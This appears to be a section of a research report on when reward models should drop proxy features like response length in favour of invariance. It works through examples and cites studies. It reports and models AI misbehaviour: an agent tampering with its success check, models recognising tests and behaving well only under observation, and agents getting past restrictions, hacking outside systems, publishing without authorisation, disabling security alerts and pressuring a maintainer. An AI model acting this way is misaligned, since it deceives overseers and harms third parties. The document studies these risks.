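Keeping a proxy is useful only if the developer knows roughly how much its relationship to value can change. The researchers who predicted bicycle rentals could look at other seasons, and those who predicted sepsis could estimate how doctors order tests. Nobody has such records for an AI system more capable than any before it. There are four reasons to doubt that a developer can set a bound without them: the system may have new abilities, it may be used on a very large scale, people may adapt to it, and it may be able to tell a test from real use.

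### Actions that training never offered

Anchor regression and related methods protect against shifts up to some multiple of the variation in the training data. If something never varied in training, any multiple of its variation is zero, so these methods don't protect against shifts in it. An action that a system could not take in training is one example.

Suppose an agent puts a weight w on appearing to succeed at its task and 1 − w on succeeding. In training it can only attempt the task, so it appears to succeed exactly when it does succeed, and no amount of training data can determine w. Later the agent becomes able to tamper with the check used to judge its success. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected value of p to the agent. Tampering always makes the agent appear to succeed but never completes the task, so its value is w. The agent therefore tampers whenever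 w is larger than p.

With a weight of 10%, this agent works honestly on a task it has a 50% chance of completing and tampers on a task it has a 5% chance of completing. Its goal is the same in both cases. The link between appearance and success was perfect for every old action and broke for one new action, so it did not weaken gradually. Developers also tend to give more capable agents harder tasks, which lowers the chance of completion, p, just as tampering becomes possible.

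Moya and colleagues analyse deployment shifts that suppress, reverse or rotate the statistics of a fixed list of spurious features, but a new action can add a feature that is not on the list.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by the company's own staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models that ran into a restriction stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. Told to post some results only on an internal channel, it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published the results. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a sequence of steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved even though each step looked acceptable.

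In effect, OpenAI's restrictions had worked partly because earlier models gave up. The restrictions held in all the earlier data, and nothing in those data showed how much they depended on the models giving up.

But the direction of this shift was predictable. OpenAI had lengthened the model's tasks on purpose, and a developer who does that knows to test on longer tasks. The company turned the failures into new tests, and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Still, as with the mouse and the cheese, somebody has to think of a new kind of situation in advance or wait for it to happen.

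### Rare inputs at a large scale

If one input in a million makes a system fail, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. This isn't strictly a shift, because the input may be as rare in deployment as it was in training, and only the number of inputs has changed. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including the bad one. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

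The guarantees for bounded shift don't rule this out, because they usually limit the average squared shift. Suppose that average may not exceed 3.1, as in the earlier example for DRIG. An input that occurs once in a million uses and moves length by 1,000 units adds only 1 to the average, so the bound allows it. The unrestricted model in the length example multiplies length by 2/3, so it would misjudge that answer by 667 units, on a scale where a typical answer lies about one unit from the average. Over a billion uses, the model would make this mistake 1,000 times without violating the guarantee. A cap on length would prevent it, but the developer would have to think of length in advance.

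According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 of the runs at random would have had a 98% chance of missing all three.

The figure is rough because it rests on only three events, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 228,000. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, since the models' task in these runs was to break into a machine as an exercise. A failure of this kind required a test environment that was open to the internet by mistake, so if few runs had such an environment, the rate among those runs was much higher.

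For most purposes, 1,000 failures in a billion uses would be an excellent record. Rare inputs undermine a shift bound only when a single failure does great harm, which is more likely for an agent with access to computer systems than for a reward model that misranks two essays. Full invariance doesn't necessarily protect against rare inputs. The invariant model in the length example is safe against an input of extreme length, but not against one that makes the fact check err.

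### People who adapt to the system

When people adapt to a model, the size of the deployment shift depends on the model itself. Unlike hospital patients, who don't change their symptoms to suit a diagnostic model, people who write for a system that scores them change what they write, and they change it more the better they understand the scoring.

Suppose padding an answer by t units takes the writer ct²/2 in effort, and each unit raises the score by w, the model's weight on length. The writer does best by adding w/c units, which raises the score by w²/c and adds w⁴/c² to the model's squared error. Padding therefore adds about five times as much squared error to the unrestricted model, whose weight on length is 2/3, as to the model built to withstand a link that weakens by up to three quarters, whose weight is 4/9.

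| Kind of padding | Error added with weight 2/3 | Error added with weight 4/9 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, t = 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 56% |
| The amount that suits the writers, c = 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 80% |

Lowering the weight on length helps more when people adapt, because it also gives them less reason to pad. But a developer who measured the shift before release, when nobody had yet tried to please the model, would have missed the effect of this adaptation. Dropping length removes the reason to pad, but writers can still exploit the fact check, for example by filling answers with true but irrelevant claims. A feature that was stable before people optimised for it may therefore become unstable once they do.

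Attackers go further than writers because they search for inputs that make a system fail. Once someone finds an input that would occur naturally once in a million uses, they can repeat it as often as they like and tell others. Average error weights such an input by its natural frequency, which no longer means much. The developer then has to consider the worst case.

According to OpenAI, its persistent model published results without authorisation as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but several contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from another company's AI system, Opus 4.7, which an outside firm was testing on the same contest. One model's unauthorised output therefore became part of the conditions in which another model worked, although no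 harm resulted because the idea was useful and the contestants gave credit.

Defenders adapt as well. Spammers have spent decades trying to get past email filters, which are still useful because their operators keep updating them. This supports fast correction more than a bound set in advance.

### Systems that recognise tests

The fourth reason is that one variable, whether the system is in training or in real use, has the same value in every training example. Training data therefore can't show what the system would do if that variable changed, and a guarantee that covers only directions that varied in training does not apply to it.

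*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this could go badly wrong. Suppose training produces a model with a goal other than the intended one, and the model understands that its developers will modify it if it misbehaves. Behaving well in training then protects its actual goal, whatever that is, from modification. Once the model can tell that modification is no longer likely, it loses that reason to behave well. The developers would see a perfect training record whether or not the model had the intended goal.

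The argument depends on a model having a goal that extends beyond its current task and being able to tell real deployment from a test. Researchers have measured the second condition more than the first. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor.

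Such awareness could make tests understate misbehaviour. In a simple model, a system misbehaves at a fixed rate when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share h of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 1/(1 − h) times its rate in tests.

| Share of tests recognised, h | Real rate as a multiple of the tested rate |
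|---|---|
| 72% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

If h is 80%, a developer can still correct the test result by multiplying it by five. As h approaches 100%, the multiple grows without limit, and so does the possible difference between testing and deployment. A developer who took the disclosures at face value would set h at 2.3% and barely correct the result. The IAPS figures don't include how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test. If h were 80% and the model also made that mistake 80% of the time, it could not tell tests from ordinary use, and the multiple would be 1.

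In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study in which they trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare but serious failures remained. Both organisations warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have influenced the results, Apollo in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers also showed that awareness of being tested caused part of the good behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

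Under the simple model, awareness could explain all of o3's improvement only if the trained model recognised at least 97% of the tests. If it recognised fewer, some of the improvement was real. This is somewhat reassuring about o3, but less so about later models, which may recognise more tests.

Counting how often models mention tests doesn't show how often they notice them. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or said less about them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, argues that people still have a chance to study this kind of reasoning directly in current models.

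Some newer evidence, however, suggests that the difference between testing and deployment can be harmless or even favourable. OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they will be evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and across models, test scores still tracked behaviour in real use. Models may respect warnings less in tests because they take the scenario for an exercise and treat the warnings as part of it.

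OpenAI's result doesn't refute Hubinger's argument, which concerns a model with something to hide, but it does mean that a gap between test and deployment isn't by itself evidence of such a model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Developers can vary the signs that a model is being tested, though not the fact that it is. One way is to build the tests from real use. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of the December post, OpenAI runs simulations on anonymised real conversations to compare how different models behave. This should work well for conversations, which are plentiful. But developers have no stock of real situations in which a model could take over a company's servers, so they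 would have to invent them. OpenAI notes that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 several companies found that models under test had reached real systems. In July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Besides Anthropic's three cases, the Associated Press lists one outside company hacked by a Meta model and three by Google's Gemini. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions that included deception and attempts to plant malicious code. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations.

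The California attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that no court has tested the claims, and that OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

These incidents had different causes, which bear on a shift bound in different ways. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions meant to contain them. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. In those cases the models' behaviour may not have shifted at all, since they did what the exercise asked, but the developers were wrong about the environment. Molige (2026), a manager at a security company, adds in the opinion article *When AI finds the path you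 didn’t know existed* that testers had told some of the models they were in a simulation while a route to the internet was open.

A developer who is mistaken about which conditions a system is in can't bound the difference between conditions, however good the statistics. But this is an ordinary engineering failure. The Associated Press notes that some critics attribute many of the incidents to poor security at the companies. If they are right, better isolation would prevent many of them without anyone having to predict how a model generalises.

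Confusion about what was real doesn't explain everything, though. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Anthropic reported that once the attack had begun, the model was very hard to steer away from it, even after being told that it was dealing with real people.

Developers can't infer how common such behaviour is from the number of incidents. Companies found many of them by searching old records, so the count rises with the effort put into searching, and only Anthropic reported the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. The incidents also happened mostly in tests of hacking ability, where a model has more reason and more skill to reach other systems than in an office.

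They are better evidence about delay. OpenAI disclosed four incidents in mid-October, two of which it had rated critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that those two came to light only months after they happened. All four happened in June, and the company discovered three of them in August or September, according to the Romanian report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul). By then OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

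### The case for small steps

The doubts so far apply to a single bound, set before release, on all later shift. A developer may not need such a bound if each change is small and the developer corrects the system after each one, because bounding the next change is then enough.

There is reason to think most steps are small. Nastl and Hardt, and Berarducci and colleagues, found that standard models usually held up in the new conditions they tested. The first study used tabular data and the second used cells. Neither involved a system that gained new abilities, but they are among the better evidence about how large shifts usually are.

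Broad pretraining should help too. Developers train a language model on a wide range of text before training it on human comparisons, so the pretraining text often covers questions that are new to the reward model. In the length example, this makes the fact check more precise. If the noise variance of the fact check falls from 1 to 1/4, the trained weight on length drops from 0.67 to 0.44, and the error when length loses its link altogether drops from 0.83 to 0.41. The argument is weaker for actions than for questions, because people have written a lot about law and medicine but very little about what an agent should do with abilities that no agent has had.

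Now suppose the link between length and value starts at k = 1 and weakens by 0.1 at every step. One developer keeps the original weights. Another refits the model after every step, so its weights are always one step out of date.

| Link in deployment, k | Never refitted | Refitted after every step | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
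| 0.4 (sixth step) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 (seventh step) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Without refitting, the model leaves the safe range at the seventh step, when its error exceeds the invariant model's. With refitting, its error is never more than 0.01 above the invariant model's, even as the link passes through zero. Once the link has clearly reversed, the refitted model does well again because it has learned to count length against an answer. Refitting three steps late raises the highest error only to 0.58. The developer did not need to know how far the link would move in total.

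Noticing a step may not take much data. If the developer knows the true value of 100 new answers, they can estimate k with a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to notice a change of 0.1. If the fact check is stable, they can get the same precision from about 1,400 unlabelled answers, because the covariance between the fact check and length equals k in this example. A stable feature can therefore be useful for monitoring a proxy as well as for replacing it.

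Staged release applies the same idea to whole systems. The developer gives a new system to a few users first, monitors the results, and widens access if no serious problems appear. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses, full release means 10 million uses a day, and the developer takes 30 days to respond. A full release would produce about 300 failures in that time. A release to 1% of users would produce about three, with a 95% chance of at least one, so the developer would probably learn of the problem with a hundredth of the harm.

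In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that theory can't predict every problem and that developers should advance in increments while measuring continuously. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

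The approach worked most clearly with OpenAI's long-running model. After the failures, OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run rather than single actions and can pause it for the user to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. In September OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. In both cases the company found the problem before the public had access to the model.

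These are a company's reports on its own work. Outsiders will be able to check some of it from November 2026, because OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

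### Undetected shifts, sudden shifts and early harm

Correcting a system after each step works only if somebody notices the step. In the staged release above, if the monitors recognise one failure in ten, the chance that the developer learns of the problem during the 30 days falls from 95% to 26%. A developer that had not learned of it would take the clean record as a reason to widen access.

Automated checks can miss failures in this way. In one of the two critical incidents, according to Financiarul, an AI grader marked some of the model's answers right and others wrong without consistently flagging that the model had obtained its data without authorisation. Retraining on marks like these can make things worse. In the same report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that graders had rewarded cheating they did not see, which makes the model more likely to use such methods again.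 This is like refitting the model in the length example to judgements by people who like long answers.

A monitored system can also cause its monitoring to fail. HeadTopics describes an OpenAI agent whose user had told it not to send messages on the company's chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

Delay matters less when shifts are slow. The model refitted three steps late still did almost as well as the invariant one. The effect of a delay depends on how much changes in the meantime, and successive AI systems can differ a great deal. One of the June incidents involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which OpenAI had replaced as its main model by the time it disclosed the case in October. A correction based on that incident would apply to a different system from the one that misbehaved.

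A sudden shift leaves the developer no time to correct the model. If the link between length and value reverses in one step, from 1 to −1, the error is 2.39 until the developer refits the model, however carefully they refitted it before. The largest jump the model can tolerate also shrinks as the proxy weakens. A model fitted at k = 1 outperforms the invariant model through a fall of 0.65, compared with 0.29 for a model fitted at k = 0.5 and 0.10 for one fitted at k = 0.2. A developer who has refitted for years as the proxy weakened is therefore more vulnerable to the next jump than at the start, though the weight on the proxy, and so the damage, eventually becomes small too.

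New abilities seem likely to cause sudden changes in behaviour. The agent in the earlier example went from never tampering to tampering as soon as it could, with no intermediate stage for a monitor to observe. Some behaviour may also depend on scale. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, coordinating through a shared message board, and a trial with a few agents might never have produced anything like it. If a system behaves well because it recognises that people are watching, every small stage of a release will go smoothly, and its behaviour will change only when oversight weakens. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

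Finally, a developer can learn from a failure only after it has happened. The trial with 1% of users produced about three failures, which is tolerable if they are bad answers but unacceptable if even one is irreversible. The 2026 incidents strengthen this concern, because the models reached other people's systems while the companies were still testing them, which was supposed to be the harmless first stage. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI conceded it had seen warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that could have led to an earlier response.

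## How should a developer choose between invariance and a cheaper proxy?

A developer who cannot bound the deployment shift still has to decide how much weight a reward model may put on response length. They could require invariance for every feature, keep any proxy that predicts well, or decide feature by feature.

### Demanding invariance throughout

The argument for full invariance is that nobody knows how much a proxy's link to value will change, and that some losses can't be undone. The post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a scenario in which companies want their AIs always to choose the most helpful, harmless and honest action, even in situations unlike any in training. It argues that an AI that tracks apparent success could behave this way in training but stop once it has enough freedom and capability to subvert oversight.

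On this view, dropping a useful proxy is the safer mistake. The reward model becomes less accurate, but the developer can see the loss in tests and pay for better evidence, such as more expert fact checks. A developer who keeps a proxy whose link to the goal later reverses may find out only after it has caused harm. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest, more mildly, that guarding against the worst case may make more sense in safety-critical fields than elsewhere. A blanket rule also avoids arguments over exceptions, each of which will look harmless because the proxy has worked so far.

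Full invariance is hard to achieve. Methods that search for invariant features often need more training environments than a developer has. Even a model that uses only true causes fails when a hidden cause shifts or people's standards change. A developer who wrongly believes that a model is invariant may also skip other safeguards.

### Keeping useful proxies

Rothenhäusler and colleagues observe that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, and consider exact invariance too conservative. The comparisons by Nastl and Hardt and by Berarducci and colleagues support this view, since standard models usually did at least as well in new conditions. If large shifts are rare, a developer who drops every proxy always gives up some performance to avoid a loss that is unlikely.

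The loss from invariance also affects users. In the length example, picking the best of 16 answers gives an expected value of 1.61 with the model that uses length and 1.25 with the invariant model. If the answers are medical advice, the worse ones can also hurt people.

Removing a proxy can also create a new bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, erred in the other direction and were more likely to score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

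The case for proxies is strongest when errors after a shift do about as much harm as ordinary errors and the system has gained no new abilities.

### Deciding feature by feature

A reward model relies on many proxies, and some do more harm than others when they fail. If longer answers stop being better, users get padded text and complain, and the developer fixes it. But an agent may tamper with the checks that would have revealed that apparent success no longer tracks real success. The developer could therefore insist on invariance for apparent success and keep length as a proxy.

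Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest finding out which variables are likely to shift and protecting only against shifts in those. But a developer also needs to know how bad each shift would be, since an unlikely shift can matter more than a likely one.

This approach needs a list of dangerous features, so a feature that nobody thought of stays in the model by default.

### How the stakes move the answer

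These three answers rest on different guesses about how likely a proxy is to fail and how much its failure would cost. In the length example, suppose the link between length and value either stays as it was in training or reverses. The model that uses length has a squared error of 1/6 in the first case and 2.39 in the second, while the invariant model's error is always 1/2. Let p be the probability of a reversal, and let an error after a reversal cost c times as much as an ordinary error. The model that uses length then has the lower expected cost if

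(1 − p)/6 + 2.39cp < (1 − p)/2 + 0.5cp.

Collecting terms, the two models tie at

p = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1.89c).

This is the earlier L/(L + G) rule with the gain from invariance, G, multiplied by c.

| Cost of an error after reversal, c | Chance of reversal above which the invariant model is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.018% |

People who would keep proxies in effect assume that c is close to 1 and p is small. Those who demand invariance think c is so large that no plausible p is small enough to justify a proxy. Those who decide feature by feature use a different c for each proxy.

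A developer who minimises worst-case error doesn't need to estimate p and only has to decide whether to count a reversal as possible. If it counts, a one-in-a-million chance affects the choice as much as an even one. Minimising average error avoids this but requires a prior over environments, which is also the weak point of Algorithm 1.

A developer who can retrain the model can also choose one between these two. When c is 1 and the chance of reversal is 15%, both models have an expected error of 0.50, while a model with weights of 0.38 on the fact check and 0.35 on length lowers it to 0.38. When c is 100 and the chance of reversal is 0.18%, the same weights are best and again lower the expected loss by about a quarter.

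The best weight on length falls to zero only at p = 1/(1 + c), which is 50% for equal stakes and about 1% when c is 100. If a reversal is more likely than that, the best model penalises length. In this two-case example, minimising average error therefore leads to exact invariance only at that one probability. Someone who wants exact invariance needs another reason, such as having no idea what p is.

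### Guarding against all but a chosen share of shifts

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a middle course between average and worst-case error. The developer chooses a share α of environments, such as 90%, and looks for the model with the lowest error that it stays within in that share of them. Their algorithm works as follows:

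1. Take a candidate model and measure its error in each training environment.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these errors, to estimate how the error varies over all the environments that might occur.
3. Read off the error that the model stays below in a share α of environments.
4. Adjust the model to lower that figure, and repeat.

Setting α = 0.5 minimises the median error, and α = 1 minimises the worst-case error. The smoothing matters because it puts some probability on errors larger than any seen in training. As α approaches 1, the algorithm pushes the model towards the same error everywhere, and in linear systems, under further conditions, it recovers the causal model.

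Suppose the link k in the length example is normally distributed across environments, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The table shows the error a developer would compare under each rule.

| Rule | Model that uses length | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| Median (α = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Worst case | no limit | 0.50 |

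A developer who chooses between these two models would thus keep length for any α up to about 0.89.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the algorithm on wildlife camera photographs, with each camera as an environment, and on a very large set of molecules divided into small groups.

| Data and method | Average error | 90th percentile | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
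| Wildlife, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Wildlife, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |
| Molecules, ordinary training | 0.051 | 0.13 | 16.04 |
| Molecules, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 7.16 |

On the molecules, the average error rose by about 4% and the worst error fell by more than half. That looks like a good trade, but each group held only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst error may reflect a few odd molecules as much as shift. On the wildlife photographs, even the average error fell. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may not have been typical of the 243 training cameras.

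Another experiment used coloured images of digits. Colour predicted the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test, while shape predicted it 75% of the time throughout. Ordinary training scored 27.9% in the test. The quantile method scored 71.4% after an initial period of ordinary training, close to the 72.1% of a model trained without colour, but only 53.4% without that initial period. In this experiment α controlled how cautious the method was but could not be read as a probability, because two environments where colour works give no indication of how often it reverses.

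Anchor regression's γ works in much the same way for normally distributed data. To protect against all but 5% of anchor values, a developer would set γ to 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with a normally distributed anchor of the same variance.

| Share of anchor values protected against | γ | Error under training conditions |
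|---|---|---|
| 68% (least squares) | 1 | 3.67 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 4.23 |
| 99.9% | 10.83 | 4.45 |
| All (causal model) | no limit | 5.00 |

Protection against all but one anchor value in 1,000 adds 0.78 to the training error, compared with 1.33 for the causal model.

The quantile rule has a serious flaw when stakes differ, because it ignores error in the excluded environments. With α = 0.95, a developer would ignore a 4% chance that the link reverses and guard fully against a 6% chance. If errors after a reversal are 100 times as harmful, then at a 4% chance of reversal the expected harm is 9.7 for the model that uses length and 2.5 for the invariant model. A developer can instead minimise the average error over the worst 5% of environments, known as the superquantile. With a 4% chance of reversal, the superquantile is 1.94 for the model that uses length and 0.50 for the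 invariant model, even without giving extra weight to errors after a reversal.

### Who could estimate the chance of a reversal?

Eastwood and colleagues describe how a developer could make α a real probability. In their example, the developer picks 100 US hospitals at random, collects and labels data from each, trains with the chosen α, and then deploys to all US hospitals. A company selling a reward model could do the same with a random sample of its customers, if it collected enough judged answers from each to see whether longer answers were better.

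The number of environments needed depends on the stakes. If the link doesn't reverse in any of 19 randomly chosen environments, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of reversal is below 15%. That is enough when errors are equally harmful everywhere. Meeting the 0.18% threshold takes about 1,700 environments without a reversal. With a hundred hospitals and no reversals, the developer could only conclude that the chance is below about 3%.

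These figures assume independent environments. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. If 1,700 customers use the same language model to write their answers, they may count as little more than one environment when that model changes.

Random sampling also covers only environments that already exist, so for a system with new abilities someone has to estimate the probability by judgement. The developer's product team is a poor choice for this, because it benefits from an accurate model and would not bear most of the harm from a reversal. Outside assessors with access to the system have less reason to bias the estimate, but they also have no record of such cases to learn from.

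A rough estimate of p may still be enough, because the developer only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 5% and errors after a reversal are no worse than others, every estimate supports keeping length. If c is 100, the threshold falls within that range, and disagreement tends to favour caution. Averaging estimates of 0.01% and 1% gives about 0.5%, well above the 0.18% threshold, so one credible high estimate can decide the choice.

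The developer can also lower c by preventing the agent from spending money or reaching outside systems, so that it does less damage when a proxy fails. If that lowers c from 100 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.18% to 1.7%. Monitoring and retraining also lower c if they shorten failures.

### How researchers weigh accuracy against robustness

Fein and colleagues found directions in the reward models' internal activity that correspond to length, an answer's position in a list and expressions of uncertainty, and subtracted them. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answer comparisons, was 70.1% before the correction. It fell to 69.3% after they removed length alone, position alone or all three features, and did not change after they removed uncertainty alone. In their statistical test, they treated a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable because the top five models on the benchmark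 differ by about that much.

This margin reflects how much reward models differ, not how much robustness is worth. Under the threshold rule, a 5-point loss would be small for removing a feature that could lead an agent to tamper with its checks, but probably too large for removing one that makes answers a little long.

The right amount of invariance to expressed uncertainty differed between models. The original models' accuracy had dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt, and removing the confidence directions did not lower benchmark performance. But Fein and colleagues also tested whether the models preferred confident wording more when an answer was likely to be right. Removing the directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half of them left the second model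 at 0.35.

Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction could not reduce this sycophancy without making the models less willing to agree when the user was right, or doing some other harm. A developer deciding feature by feature may therefore find that a feature with severe consequences can't be removed without side effects.

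Other researchers report that robustness and accuracy improved together. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that their method raised accuracy by 13.18% on the safety questions in RewardBench, where errors are likely to do the most harm. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* argues for reducing reliance on length and style because this makes training more stable and improves generalisation, but cautions that results in deployment will also depend on the preference data and surrounding safety measures.

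Label accuracy may also be the wrong basis for this choice. *R-Align* (2026) measured how often reward models that explain their verdicts gave correct verdicts with unsound explanations. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, the rate was 59.0% for one model and 40.0% for another. If those explanations reflect how the models judge, some of the accuracy that a developer gives up for invariance was already unreliable. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the rates are only a rough guide.

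*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) offers a way to handle features that nobody has listed. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to detect reliance on unstable ones and intervene without retraining. This would partly answer the objection to deciding feature by feature, provided the method also detects features that have not yet caused trouble.

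Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, try to make a model robust using a limited number of ties. They estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, then train on the most effective ones. A version that needs less computation picks the ties that the model scores most unequally. In their tests, both versions reduced this reliance about as much as randomly chosen ties did, but with fewer ties.

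Their measure of reliance, for uncorrelated features, is the square of a feature's weight times its variance in the training data. Suppose length has a weight of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and signs of tampering have a weight of 2 but a variance of only 0.001, because tampering was rare in training. Length then contributes 0.04 and tampering 0.004, so the budget would go mainly to length. A developer who cares more about tampering would have to multiply each contribution by the harm that feature's failure would cause before choosing the ties.
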